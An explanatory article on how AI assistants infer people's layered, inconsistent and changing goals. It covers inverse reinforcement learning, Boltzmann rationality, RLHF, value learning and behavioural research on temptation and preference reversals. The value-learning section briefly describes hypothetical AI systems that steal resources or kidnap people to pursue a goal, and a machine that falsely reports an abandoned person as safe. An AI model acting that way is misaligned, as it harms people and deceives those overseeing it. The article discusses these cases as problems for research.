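# How an AI assistant can infer a person's layered, inconsistent and changing goals

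## Inferring goals from what people do and say

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do, what they say and the situation they are in. A goal is any state of affairs or activity that the person wants, whether or not they have said so. AI researchers study goal inference because an assistant that follows instructions literally serves people badly. A request leaves out most of what the speaker takes for granted, and it may conflict with the speaker's earlier requests. Research on machines that learn what people want and then act on it is called value learning. Much of its mathematics comes from economics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

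Suppose Alice, who has had some health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She orders a salad on each of the next two evenings and a burger on the third. On the fourth evening, she tells the assistant to order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a stricter version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in which Alice also tells the assistant at the outset to refuse any future request for unhealthy food.

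Several explanations fit the four evenings, and they call for different responses from the assistant. Alice may never have cared much about healthy food. She may still want to eat better and be having a weak moment, or she may have thought it over and decided that life is too short to worry about it. The burger may also have been for a friend's birthday, in which case the assistant can infer almost nothing from it.

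Eating better is an explicit goal, because Alice stated it. She also has implicit goals, which an assistant must infer from her actions, the context or background knowledge. For example, she presumably wants the food to arrive hot and not cost too much. An intrinsic goal (many papers say "terminal goal") is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something they want because they expect it to lead to something else. Alice probably wants salad only for her health, but the pleasure of a burger may well be an intrinsic goal. An assistant that mistakes salad for an intrinsic goal will keep recommending it even after her doctor has told her that the real problem is salt, which the dressing is high in.

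Goals can also be inconsistent or change over time, and the two are easy to confuse. Alice's goals are inconsistent if they conflict during the same period, so that no single ranking of dinners explains everything she does and says. For example, she might order the burger at nine in the evening, regret it at breakfast and do the same again on Friday. Her goals change if a later ranking replaces an earlier one. This could happen if her test results come back fine and she stops caring about her diet. Her orders could be identical in both cases, but she may be grateful for a reminder of what she asked for in the first case and would find it a nuisance in the second.

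### Rewards, planners and inference in reverse

To model Alice's story on a computer, researchers break it into parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, including the time, what is in the fridge, and Alice's hunger and health. An action is something she can do in that state, such as ordering a salad. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how much she wants it, not counting what it leads to. The value of a state is the reward she can expect from that state onwards, so an unpleasant state, such as sitting in a dentist's waiting room, can still have a high value if it leads to better ones.

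The remaining part is the planner, which turns a person's reward function into behaviour and includes their biases and limits. Suppose a burger is worth 3 to Alice tonight and leaves her in a state worth 5, while a salad is worth 1 tonight and leaves her in a state worth 8. If her planner gives the future full weight, the burger scores 3 + 5 = 8 and the salad 1 + 8 = 9, so she orders the salad. If it gives the future half weight, the burger scores 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 and the salad 1 + 4 = 5, so she orders the burger. Her reward function is the same in both cases, but an observer sees only what she orders.

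Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the inverse problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because that makes everything Alice could eat equally good.

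An assistant that had worked out what Alice likes about her food could suggest a restaurant she has never tried, while one that only imitated her first three orders would send her a burger every third evening. Inferring preferences from behaviour can work at scale in favourable conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, identify Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its developers fitted a function for travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24 percent. An early study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in trips held back for testing. Drivers' goals are relatively easy to infer, though, because drivers mostly want to reach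 a destination and rarely wish they didn't want to go there.

With many reward functions in play, one option is to keep them all and track how likely each one is. Ramachandran and Amir took this approach in 2007, under the name of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It rests on Bayes' rule, which for a candidate reward function R reads:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the candidate was before anyone watched Alice. The middle term is how probable her behaviour would be if R were her reward function. Multiplying the two for each candidate, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives how plausible each candidate is after her behaviour is observed.

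### Boltzmann rationality, with numbers

The middle term is where the planner comes in, because nobody can say how probable a burger is without some idea of how Alice gets from wanting to ordering. The usual idea is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent paper on the Bayesian method, still adopts it as the standard model. For a single choice, the probability of option a is

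P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

Here U(a) is the utility of the option, which in a problem with many steps means its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person chooses better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option.

Now give the assistant two candidates. According to the first, Alice prefers salad, with a utility of 2 for salad and 1 for a burger. According to the second, she prefers burgers and the numbers trade places. Set β = 1 and start both candidates at 0.5. If Alice prefers salad, the probability that she orders one on a given evening is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 0.73. If she prefers burgers it is 0.27. So after the first salad, Bayes' rule gives

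P(prefers salad | salad) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

Every further salad multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by e, about 2.72, and every burger divides them by the same amount. Counting the fast-food order as another burger, the four evenings go like this:

| Evening | Alice orders | Odds that she prefers salad | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
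| 1 | Salad | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Salad | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Burger | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Fast food | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

After two salads and a burger, the probability is 0.73, the same as after one salad. If Alice prefers salad, the formula can treat the burger only as noise, a slip that happens about one time in four, so the burger cancels out one salad. After the fourth evening, the assistant is as uncertain about her preference as it was at the start.

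The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the order of the meals. Only the number of salads minus the number of burgers matters, so two burgers followed by two salads give the same result as two salads followed by two burgers, though a dietitian would view the two sequences very differently. The calculation therefore can't detect a change in what the person wants.

The calculation also ignores what Alice said, though it could include it. Her request for help is one more piece of behaviour, and if people who prefer salad are four times as likely as burger lovers to make it, the odds start at 4 to 1 and the final probability is 0.80 instead of 0.50. But that factor of four has to come from data about other people or from a guess, and the answer now depends heavily on it. Somebody also has to supply the candidate hypotheses, because Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the ones it starts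 with. The list here leaves out "Alice wants to eat better and gives in when she is tired", which is a good hypothesis and probably the one a friend would think of first.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists and computer scientists separately arrived at nearly the same formula but interpreted the "noise" in it differently. In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, the noise represents error, so Alice meant to maximise her reward but made a mistake. In the economists' models, it represents things Alice knows that the observer cannot see, such as the friend's birthday, and her choice looks random only from outside. An assistant might try to talk her out of the burger if it took the first view, but would order it if it took the second.

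The Boltzmann formula is also a poor description of how fallible people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who fit the formula exactly would estimate the value of every action perfectly, then choose among them with a little randomness. People with limited time and knowledge do not choose this way. The formula is probably still used because it is easy to compute with and allows for occasional mistakes.

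### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learner prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells a classic parable about this. Researchers wanted a program that could spot tanks hidden among trees. They photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the woods with tanks on a cloudy day. The program did extremely well, even on photographs from those two days that it had not trained on. It did badly on new pictures because it had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. "There is a tank" and "the sky is grey" fitted the training pictures equally well, and the program's inductive bias favoured the second explanation.

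Alice's orders have the same weakness. If both salads happened to be the cheapest thing on the menu, then "she likes salad" and "she likes to save money" explain her choices equally well, and watching her order a hundred more times at the same prices won't show which is right. Seeing what she orders when the salad costs more than the burger might. Other ambiguities are harder to resolve. For example, behaviour alone, without further assumptions, provably cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes.

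Every method of inverse reinforcement learning therefore has a built-in bias. Ng and Russell chose the reward function that set the observed behaviour furthest apart from its alternatives. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir later showed that this choice amounts to a prior under which most things carry no reward. That prior may suit a robot looking for one exit from a maze, but it is less suited to a person who cares a little about many things.

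### Learning from comparisons: RLHF

The assistants most people use learned what counts as a good answer through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the foundational technique of the current era in AI alignment. RLHF relies on people's comparisons between answers instead of observations of how they act.

The modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to assign rewards that would predict their answers, on the assumption that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward. With two options, this is the same formula that gave 0.73 for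 Alice's salad. Meanwhile, a second network learned to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

Tired contractors sometimes press the wrong button even when one option is far better than the other, but the formula implies that they almost never do. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability that the person chooses the better clip never rises above 0.95.

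*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model trained on them. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model trained on some 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers. Developers usually add a penalty at this stage to keep the model from drifting too far from where it started, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

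Ouyang and colleagues wanted the model to serve both explicit intentions, such as following an instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful. But they say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Alice is not in that group, so the reward model estimates what those people would think of a reply to someone like her.

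It is also an estimate from one moment. According to Carroll and colleagues, existing alignment techniques model human preferences with a single, static reward function. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the training signal stays fixed after developers collect the data, while the user and the world change. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people also judge a response right after reading it, before they see its consequences. For example, a contractor can judge a meal plan in a minute, but Alice will need months to find out whether it was any good.

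In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that developers typically fix the rationality parameter β at one value for every person and every comparison, which treats all departures from the true preference as uniform random error. But many departures are systematic. People cling to the first figure they hear, and they favour immediate rewards too strongly over later ones. If most contractors err in the same direction, the errors do not average out, and the reward model learns them as preferences.

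Still, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula underlying RLHF as a useful approximation that often works well, and for judging whether a summary is clear, it probably is. An assistant trained with a static reward model can also still pick up Alice's goals in conversation. But the standard used to judge such conversations in training came from other people, at an earlier date, on the assumption that what a person prefers now is what they want.

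### Learning enough for a task, or everything

Ng and Russell intended their method for modelling how animals and humans learn, and for building agents that behave successfully in a particular domain. People worried about very capable AI had the larger ambition of building a machine that learns what to care about in general. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) is an early example. The best-known statement of the problem came from Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer, whose instructions did not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Patching the instructions would not help for long, because the system would look for another route that nobody had thought to forbid. He observed that nobody can write down by hand what a cat looks like in a video, but a program can learn it from examples,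 and perhaps a program could learn human values in a similar way.

Soares saw inverse reinforcement learning as a start on inferring people's goals, but thought existing versions fell short, partly because people care about the world and not just what they observe of it. If a machine abandons your friend in a dangerous place and tells you the friend is safe, you may be content with everything you see, even though you want your friend to actually be safe. He also warned that human preferences are "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory".

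In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a spectrum of how much an AI learns about a person's values. At the narrow end, it learns the subgoals and instrumental values the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. At the ambitious end, it learns their preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing those outcomes if the person died tomorrow, and it might pursue quite different subgoals from theirs. *What is narrow value learning?* defines the narrow kind a little differently, as any method that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, including plain imitation.

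*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) defines ambitious value learning as learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI could pursue it more capably than they can. The argument for attempting this is that a machine restricted to imitating people can at best match them. Shah doubts that ambitious value learning is the right thing to aim for. To do better than people by their own standards, a system needs a good model of the mistakes they make, and if that model is wrong, the system will learn the wrong values. Christiano suspects that for many questions people have no unified "what I want" to find.

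The narrow approach is easier, but Christiano concedes that it has an obvious weakness. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than its user, but it couldn't carry them out if it only helped with the user's own plans. Still, he thinks the approach can achieve more than it first appears to. People have some clear instrumental goals, such as understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems, and a machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these. It could also help people deliberate about their other goals.

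Even in a seemingly narrow task like ordering dinner, Christiano's narrow assistant may correct errors that its user would recognise as errors. Whether Alice's fast food is such an error depends on why she wanted the salads.

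## How human goals are layered, inconsistent and changeable

Psychologists, philosophers and economists have found that people rarely have a single, fixed ranking of their options. They want things at several levels at once, and they choose differently for next week than for tonight. If Alice ranked dinners the same way every evening, however anyone asked her about them, an assistant could work out her ranking from enough of her orders and follow it.

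### Four layers of preference

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers that coexist and can conflict. The first two are short-term wants, which are urges for comfort, pleasure or relief, and instrumental goals. The third is identity commitments, the plans and standards people follow to stay true to who they think they are, such as a vegetarian or a reliable friend. The fourth is values, which are more abstract and slower to change, and which people in many cultures organise around the same few themes, such as security, achievement and benevolence.

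All four layers could be present when Alice orders fast food. She craves something salty, but she still sees salad as a way to get healthier, and she likes to think of herself as someone who sticks to a plan. She also values security, which for her includes staying out of hospital. The order serves only the craving, but that doesn't make it a mistake, because no rule determines which layer should take priority.

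Kanwal and Tran assembled the layers from other people's research and did not test them as a set. The layers also overlap. For the same woman, running can be a means to health, part of how she sees herself and sometimes a pleasure.

Psychologists have studied the instrumental layer in some detail. The theory of goal systems, published by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues in 2002, describes a person's ends and means as a network. Several means can serve one end, which they call equifinality. For example, Alice could get healthier by eating salad, swimming or cutting down on salt. One means can also serve several ends, which they call multifinality. A burger with a friend feeds Alice, gives her pleasure and keeps the friendship going.

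Both properties make goals harder to infer. Because of equifinality, a skipped salad is weak evidence that Alice has given up on her health, as she may have gone swimming instead. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often keep a goal but change how they pursue it when circumstances change. Because of multifinality, the assistant can't tell which goal an action serves, even when the action is a regular habit. If it has the same burger delivered to her flat, Alice may lose most of what she wanted from the evening.

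### Desires about desires

The identity layer draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him to act. A willing addict is glad to have the desire and would try to revive it if it faded. A third addict, whom he called a wanton, wants the drug and has no view on whether that desire should move him to act.

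All three take the drug, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour alone. Alice's orders alone don't show which of her desires she wants to act on either. In the stricter version of her story, however, her instruction to refuse future requests for unhealthy food is direct evidence of this.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so its higher level doesn't explain why it should take priority. Alice might wish she didn't crave burgers, and also wish she worried less about what she eats. Both wishes are higher-level, so an assistant can't settle the conflict between them by choosing the higher one.

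### Temptation

Contradictions between a person's choices have four common causes: temptation, a difference in context, preferences that people construct when asked, and a real change of mind.

In the classic experiment on temptation, Read and van Leeuwen (1998, *Predicting Hunger*) asked 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. A week later the researchers returned with plenty of every snack and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked each person what they wanted now. They also varied hunger by making each visit either just after lunch or late in the afternoon.

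In a study described in *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a review of research on choices between the present and the future, people chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks, first in advance and then on the spot. The share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 51 percent to 83 percent. About seven in ten of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about one in twenty of the others switched to fruit. Purely random errors, like those in the Boltzmann model, would have produced about as many switches in each direction.

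A mistaken forecast of hunger can't explain the result either. Among people who made both choices just after lunch, the share choosing an unhealthy snack still rose from 26 to 70 percent. Read and van Leeuwen compare their participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers can feel how strong the craving is, but they demand self-control from their future selves that they won't exercise now. This is called time inconsistency, which means making a plan and later preferring to abandon it without having learned anything new. Economists usually explain it by the extra weight people give to immediate pleasures and burdens.

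A similar experiment with films is harder to interpret. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) asked people to pick films to watch over several days, either all at once or one at a time. The 24 films included both highbrow films, such as *Schindler's List*, and lowbrow films, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. For the first viewing, 66 percent picked a lowbrow film, compared with 37 percent for the second and 29 percent for the third.

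Temptation would produce this pattern, but a taste for variety might too. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) found that people who choose several items together for later pick a more varied set than people who choose each item just before consuming it. Someone choosing three films at once might include *Schindler's List* for variety. A taste for variety can't explain the snack result, because each person chose only one snack.

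Later researchers looked for both effects outside the laboratory. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied 4,474 customers of an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers took longer to return highbrow films. They were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if the more highbrow one had come first, but only by 1.3 percent, from a baseline of 12 percent. The delay in returning highbrow films shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that people can learn about their own habits.

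The evidence on food is stronger. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) ran a free grocery delivery scheme for 389 customers in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Customers ordered a week ahead, and on delivery day the driver unexpectedly let them swap up to four items. About 46 percent swapped at least one, and the new baskets contained fewer fruits and vegetables and more fat.

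If temptation explains Alice's fast food, the assistant should give weight to what she asked for earlier. It could remind her of her plan, suggest a healthier dinner that she would enjoy or, if she has asked for that, refuse the order. But an assistant that waits for an instruction like Alice's will miss many of the people who would benefit from one. In later weeks, Sadoff and colleagues let customers give up the right to swap. Sixty percent of those who had stuck to their first order accepted, compared with 44 percent of those who had swapped.

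Holding everyone to their plans can also leave some people worse off. Sadoff and colleagues estimated how much customers valued different features of food, such as its fat content, and used the estimates to predict who would be worse off if nobody could swap. About 15 percent of customers would be worse off judged by the preferences they showed in advance, and about 30 percent judged by their preferences at the door.

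The researchers made a separate estimate to settle disagreements between the two standards. They based it on foods that customers had never swapped, where advance and immediate choices agreed. By this measure, swapping harmed half of the customers who did it. A rule that bound only the customers harmed by swapping would leave between 0.2 and 7 percent of customers worse off, depending on which preferences were used to judge. An assistant could similarly look at what Alice orders consistently before deciding whether a particular burger is a lapse.

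### A difference in context

People often want different things in different circumstances without contradicting themselves. If Alice has salad at home and burgers at birthday parties, one preference that depends on the occasion explains both. To recognize it, the assistant needs to record the occasion with each choice, whereas reminding her about her diet would only irritate her.

The harder cases arise when a person's present state affects a choice for a time when their state will be different. In the Amsterdam experiment, some people chose a snack to receive just after lunch the following week. Of those who chose while hungry, 44 percent picked an unhealthy snack, against 26 percent of those who chose after lunch. Both groups would get the snack at the same time of day, so their hunger when choosing should have made no difference. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap between a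 person's present and future selves.

Empathy gaps occur with states other than hunger. In an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen describe, participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they didn't foresee how curious the questions would make them.

An assistant should respond to an empathy gap by helping the person decide at a better time. If Alice does her weekly grocery order at five in the afternoon, when she is hungry, the assistant could suggest ordering after dinner or let her review the basket the next morning. Overruling the order would be a mistake, because she may really want some of the biscuits she added.

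### Preferences constructed when asked

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can reverse a preference when only the question changes. They offered 173 participants pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. One bet in a typical pair gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet they would rather play, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

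In one experiment, many participants chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the 173 participants, 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by paying participants according to their decisions and testing a long list of alternative explanations, but the pattern persisted.

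Wording can have a similar effect. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived rather than how many died, though the odds were the same. One explanation is that people often have no stored ranking to consult, so they form a preference when asked for one. Slovic and others call such preferences constructed.

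If Alice has no settled preference between lentil soup and grilled fish, the assistant can't discover one by asking better questions, and the wording of its question will partly determine her answer. It shouldn't store her first answer as a fact about her. It could ask in two different ways and, if her answers differ, treat that as a sign that she doesn't much mind. It could also let her try both dishes.

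Making a choice can change what a person wants. According to Kanwal and Tran, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. For example, if an assistant always lists fish first when suggesting dinner, the user may choose it and come to like it more. This is one reason Kanwal and Tran want limits on how AI systems influence preferences.

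Not every preference is this malleable. Someone with a peanut allergy will avoid peanuts however anyone phrases the question.

### A real change of mind

People's goals also change in lasting ways. Kanwal and Tran describe a typical course over a lifetime, in which teenagers are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers' opinions, while older adults care more about emotional well-being and close relationships.

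People seem to underestimate such changes in themselves. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published research on the personalities, values and tastes of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than slightly younger people predicted. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now. The researchers called this underestimation the end of history illusion.

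The obvious weakness of the research is that it relies on memory. A gap between remembered and predicted change could mean that people expect too little change or that they remember too much. Read and van Leeuwen discuss evidence that people may remember too much because they reconstruct their past attitudes partly from theories about how people change. For example, people who believe that everyone grows more conservative with age remember having been more liberal than they were. Quoidbach and colleagues answered this objection for personality, though not for taste in music, by comparing their results with a survey that had followed one group of adults for about a decade. People's predictions fell short of the change the survey had measured.

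When Alice has a real change of mind, the assistant should drop the old goal and stop reminding her of it. If people do underestimate how much they will change, her instruction to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food is also riskier than she thinks, because it will bind her later and she can't predict well what she will want then. The assistant could suggest that the instruction expire after three months unless she renews it.

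### How much of the inconsistency is real?

Some economists think that people are more consistent than these experiments suggest. Ericson and Laibson stress that consistent preferences can lead to inconsistent choices. They therefore call preferences "present-focused" instead of the more common "present-biased", which implies that the behaviour is a mistake.

People with consistent preferences could still produce the snack result if resisting temptation is unpleasant. Suppose Alice would get 5 units of benefit from an apple and 3 from a chocolate bar, but loses 4 if she turns down chocolate that is in front of her. If she can arrange for only the apple to be available, she gets 5. If both are available, the apple is worth only 5 − 4 = 1 to her, so she takes the chocolate and gets 3. She can know all this a week ahead and have the same preferences throughout, but choose differently because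 the available options have changed.

This model also suggests another reading of the grocery study. Sadoff and colleagues think the customers with the worst self-control problems were often unaware of them. But Ericson and Laibson point out that someone who always resists temptation may still want to remove it, to avoid the effort of resisting. That could be why so many customers who had never swapped anything gave up the right to swap.

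Uncertainty is another possible explanation, because it can be sensible to take a smaller reward now if a later one might never arrive. In one series of experiments, children could have one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited until the researcher returned. Some waited for a while and then took the single marshmallow. Ericson and Laibson cite the argument that these children may have been learning how long the researcher was likely to be away, rather than running out of willpower. After waiting ten minutes, a child may reasonably conclude that the researcher won't be back soon.

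People may also misjudge time, so that a one-day delay feels long when it starts today and short when it starts next month. Ericson and Laibson compare this to an optical illusion.

These explanations call for different kinds of help. If resisting the burger is unpleasant, Alice will be glad to have burgers taken off the menu. If she is worried that the salad will arrive late, she will want a reliable delivery time and would object to losing the burger. If she misjudges delays, a calendar may help her more than a restriction.

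Some inconsistencies may come from the effort of thinking. People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and to dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and economists have usually treated both tendencies as attitudes to risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by removing the risk. Participants valued certain payments that had been broken into parts to look like lotteries. The same patterns appeared, often just as strongly, and the people who showed them most with certain payments also tended to show them with real lotteries. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to reflect mistakes in handling a complicated description. An assistant that inferred a fear of losses from such choices might be mistaking a person's difficulty with the calculation for a preference, and it could help more by doing the calculation.

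People also seem to want to be consistent, at least in principle. In a laboratory study that Decision Science News describes, participants read simple explanations of rules for consistent choice, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They could then make their own choices or accept the rule and have it applied for them. They accepted the rules about 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for control rules that said the reverse. But when their own choices broke a rule they had accepted, only 47 percent resolved the conflict by changing the choices. If the assistant tells Alice that her order contradicts her plan, it should be prepared for her to keep the burger.

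## Recovering goals that a person has not stated

When Alice asks her assistant to order dinner, her words convey only part of what she wants. What she did earlier, what is in her kitchen and what she could have said instead are also evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a single formula can handle most kinds of evidence, so an assistant doesn't need a separate method for each of them and another way to weigh them against one another.

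### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody ever listed them. The options might be two video clips, all the routes someone could have walked or all the sentences they could have spoken. Because a reward function scores behaviour rather than sentences or button presses, the method also needs a grounding function, which translates each option into something the assistant could do. The person then chooses according to Boltzmann rationality:

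P(c | r) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

Here c is the option, ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for and r is the person's reward function. If an option fits several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

Suppose someone switches off a robot, leaving it standing still, when they could have let it carry on. Their choice is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do was worse than standing still, and the robot can apply that lesson on other days too.

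The same reasoning works for instructions. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stay put would probably have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning.

For example, suppose a menu has a salad, a lentil soup and a burger, and Alice asks for "something without meat" when she could have named a dish. She may want only the salad, so that it is worth 4 to her and the other dishes 0, or she may like both the salad and the soup, so that each is worth 4 and the burger 0. With β = 1, the probability that she makes this request is 0.12 if she wants only the salad, because naming it would have served her much better, and 0.33 if she likes both. If the two possibilities start at 0.50 each, her request raises the probability that she likes both to 0.74. A literal reading would leave it at 0.50, because the request is compatible with either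 possibility.

The result depends on the assistant knowing Alice's options. If she hadn't noticed the salad on the menu, she couldn't have asked for it by name, and her request would be no evidence that she would enjoy the soup. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to worse inferences.

An assistant also needs to interpret praise and criticism carefully, because people tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it. If Alice gives a thumbs-down to a salad that came an hour late, she may only mean that she expected it on time. An assistant could wrongly conclude that she dislikes salad.

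The assistant combines signals by multiplying their probabilities under each candidate reward function, as it did with Alice's four dinners. This assumes the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed. If the same craving led Alice to open a burger restaurant's menu and then to send her message, the assistant would count the craving twice.

The kind of signal a person chooses to give is also evidence about their goals. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it or spoken to it, so they probably thought stopping it was the better remedy. Similarly, if Alice cancels an order when she could have swapped one dish, the problem is probably bigger than the dish.

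### Evidence from an untouched vase

A person's surroundings are also evidence of their goals, because the person has been acting on their preferences there. In the main example of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a robot has instructions to go to a door, and a vase stands in the way. Nobody has mentioned the vase, but it is still intact after the owner has been walking around the room for some time. An owner who didn't care about the vase might well have knocked it over by now, so its condition suggests that the owner wants it unbroken.

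For each candidate reward function, the algorithm works out how the owner would probably have behaved. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced the room as it is:

P(room now | r) = sum of P(history | r) over every history that ends in this room

If the owner didn't care about vases, many of the likely histories would end with a broken vase, so the intact vase is evidence for candidate rewards that penalise breaking it. The robot adds the inferred reward to the one in its instructions and plans using the sum.

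The researchers tested the method in small simulated rooms against a robot that followed its instructions literally and two that tried to avoid side effects. One of these two penalised any difference from the starting state, and the other penalised changes it couldn't undo. Only the literal robot broke the vase. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot that penalised any difference broke the train to keep it in the same place. In another room, which had apple trees and a basket with two apples, the robots had no instructions. Only the robot that used the new method went on picking apples.

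The method failed when the vase stood far from the owner's usual route. The owner wouldn't have broken the vase there whether or not they cared about it, so finding it intact was not evidence that they wanted it intact, and the robot walked through it. When the robot didn't know where the owner had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the routes the owner might have taken passed through that spot. An untouched object is evidence of a preference only if the person had an opportunity to touch it. If Alice has an unopened bag of lentils at the front of her cupboard, she may dislike lentils, but if the bag is behind the flour, she may have forgotten it.

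The robot also has to assume how long the owner has been there. Two picked apples suggest enthusiasm if the owner arrived a few minutes ago, but indifference if the owner has been there all day. When the assumed period was too long, the robot became worse at inferring tasks such as picking apples but still learned what to avoid.

In these tests the robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the researchers had chosen by hand which features of a room could matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the hand-picked features with learned ones and samples possible histories by working backwards from the present. The paper acknowledges that the state of the world can't completely replace other information about what people want. Some wishes also leave no trace because nobody had to act on them. Shah and colleagues note that their method would not infer that people want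 the air to contain oxygen.

### From a request to a helpful act

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goals from their actions and words together. In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but the plates suggest three of each.

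CLIPS starts with a list of possible goals and gives each the same prior probability. For each goal, it computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant, assuming that the person has such a plan in mind and expects the assistant to carry out its part. It then calculates how probable the person's actions so far would be under each plan, using the Boltzmann formula with costs in place of rewards.

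The assistant leaves its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, an assistant that had done nothing so far might take its inaction as evidence that the person's goal required no help.

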